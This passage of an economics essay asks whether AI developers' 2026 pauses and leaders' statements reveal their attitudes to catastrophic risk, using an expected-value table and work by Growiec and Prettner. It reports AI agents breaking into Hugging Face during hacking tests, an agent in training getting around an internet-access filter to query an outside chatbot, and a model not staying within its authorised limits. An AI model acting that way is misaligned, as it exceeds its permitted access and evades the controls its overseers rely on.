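Developers' decisions involve much larger stakes than any experiment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out the conditions for developing more powerful AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that with this version Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

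OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. As Axios reported in August, OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

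According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a wider pause covering all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

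Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. None of these reports suggests that OpenAI's decisions depended on what its rivals did.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whether or not others followed, but the other two proposals can't work unless others take part. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". According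 to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### Why a pause doesn't reveal an attitude to risk

Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* that a household may buy a lot of insurance because it dislikes risk or because it expects to make a claim. A developer's pause has even more possible explanations.

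Suppose a risk-neutral developer worth $100 billion thinks that continuing to train a model has a 1.5% chance of causing an incident that would cost it $40 billion. Pausing would remove this risk but cost $1 billion in lost business. The developer continues, because that leaves it with $99.4 billion on average, compared with $99 billion if it pauses. Any one of the changes below would make it pause.

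| Change | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $99.4 billion | $99.0 billion | Continue |
| The developer now puts the risk at 4% | $98.4 billion | $99.0 billion | Pause |
| Damages and lost customers would cost it $90 billion | $98.7 billion | $99.0 billion | Pause |
| The prize is smaller, so a pause costs only $0.5 billion | $99.4 billion | $99.5 billion | Pause |
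| It expects rivals to pause too, so a pause costs only $0.2 billion | $99.4 billion | $99.8 billion | Pause |
| It is risk averse, with a γ of 3 | $98.7 billion | $99.0 billion | Pause |

A risk-averse developer and a risk-neutral one that could face heavy damages both put the value of continuing at $98.7 billion. Someone who sees only that a developer has paused can't tell which of the two it is.

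Several of these changes may happen together. When a company's agents break into another company, its managers learn that their controls are weaker than they thought. The company may also have to pay damages and may lose customers' confidence. We would therefore expect even a risk-neutral company to pause, as OpenAI did, after learning something so alarming. OpenAI's pauses may also reflect real fear of catastrophe, but we can't tell from the pauses alone. Similarly, Amodei's proposal for the industry to coordinate could reduce what every company loses by pausing without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

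A developer's decision to continue is just as hard to interpret. It may continue because it is willing to take risks, because it thinks the danger is small, because most of the harm would fall on other people, or because it expects a rival to take the same risk anyway.

With enough data, economists can separate some of these causes. Starc and colleagues show how to use people's choices from menus of insurance plans to distinguish their attitudes to risk from the risks they face. Nobody has offered developers a comparable menu of development pauses at different prices. Developers made only a few major decisions in 2026, while their models, their rivals and their knowledge of the dangers kept changing.

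### Whether the heads of AI laboratories are unusually unafraid

Growiec and Prettner suggest that the people who decide whether to deploy transformative AI may include political leaders and heads of AI laboratories whose public appearances and careers point to "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". If a few such people decide for everyone, humanity could act as if it were much less risk averse than the average person. Growiec and Prettner's other explanation is that competition between companies or countries may make these leaders feel forced to take the gamble.

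A career full of business risks is weak evidence that someone is unafraid of extinction. Suppose founders come from the boldest thousandth of the population about money, and that boldness about money correlates with boldness about extinction at 0.17, the average Bagaïni and colleagues found between measures of more ordinary risks. If both follow a bell curve, the average founder would be bolder about extinction than about 72% of people. The true correlation could be lower, which would make the average founder less unusual.

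Leaders' statements about the danger seem to be stronger evidence. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner reported that Altman, Amodei and Musk had said in interviews that the probability of an AI catastrophe was about 10–25%, while their companies continued to develop AI. By comparison, in March 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a probability of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. If the three leaders meant what they said, they continued even though they did not consider the danger negligible.

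Growiec and Prettner don't date these interviews, and leaders' statements can change. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In an interview shortly before the OpenAI board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have learned more about AI in those years, or had new reasons to reassure investors and regulators.

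A leader's stated probability of catastrophe can also be much higher than the risk they accept by carrying on. Suppose the head of a laboratory thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company continues and 19.5% if it stops, because rivals would go ahead anyway. By continuing, this person accepts only half a percentage point of extra risk.

Growiec and Prettner represent bold decision-makers with a γ of 1 or less. But decision-makers with a higher γ can be just as bold if they place a low value on being alive or fear losing the race, so a low γ is only one of several ways to represent what these leaders have done.

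The events of 2026 fit the competitive explanation somewhat better. Someone who fears catastrophe but expects rivals to go ahead has a reason to pause only when ahead of them, which is close to the condition Semafor reported in Anthropic's policy. Someone indifferent to catastrophe would have no reason to pause except to reassure the public. Amodei's call for coordination also makes sense for someone who wants to slow down, but not alone. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company that simply wanted to keep its options open could adopt the same policy and support the same proposals.

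A slowdown that every major rival had joined and outsiders could verify would be a better test. Laboratory heads could then no longer say that a competitor would take the risk anyway. If one of them still refused to slow down, low aversion to existential risk would become a more plausible explanation, though that person might also think the danger was small or the benefits of AI very large.
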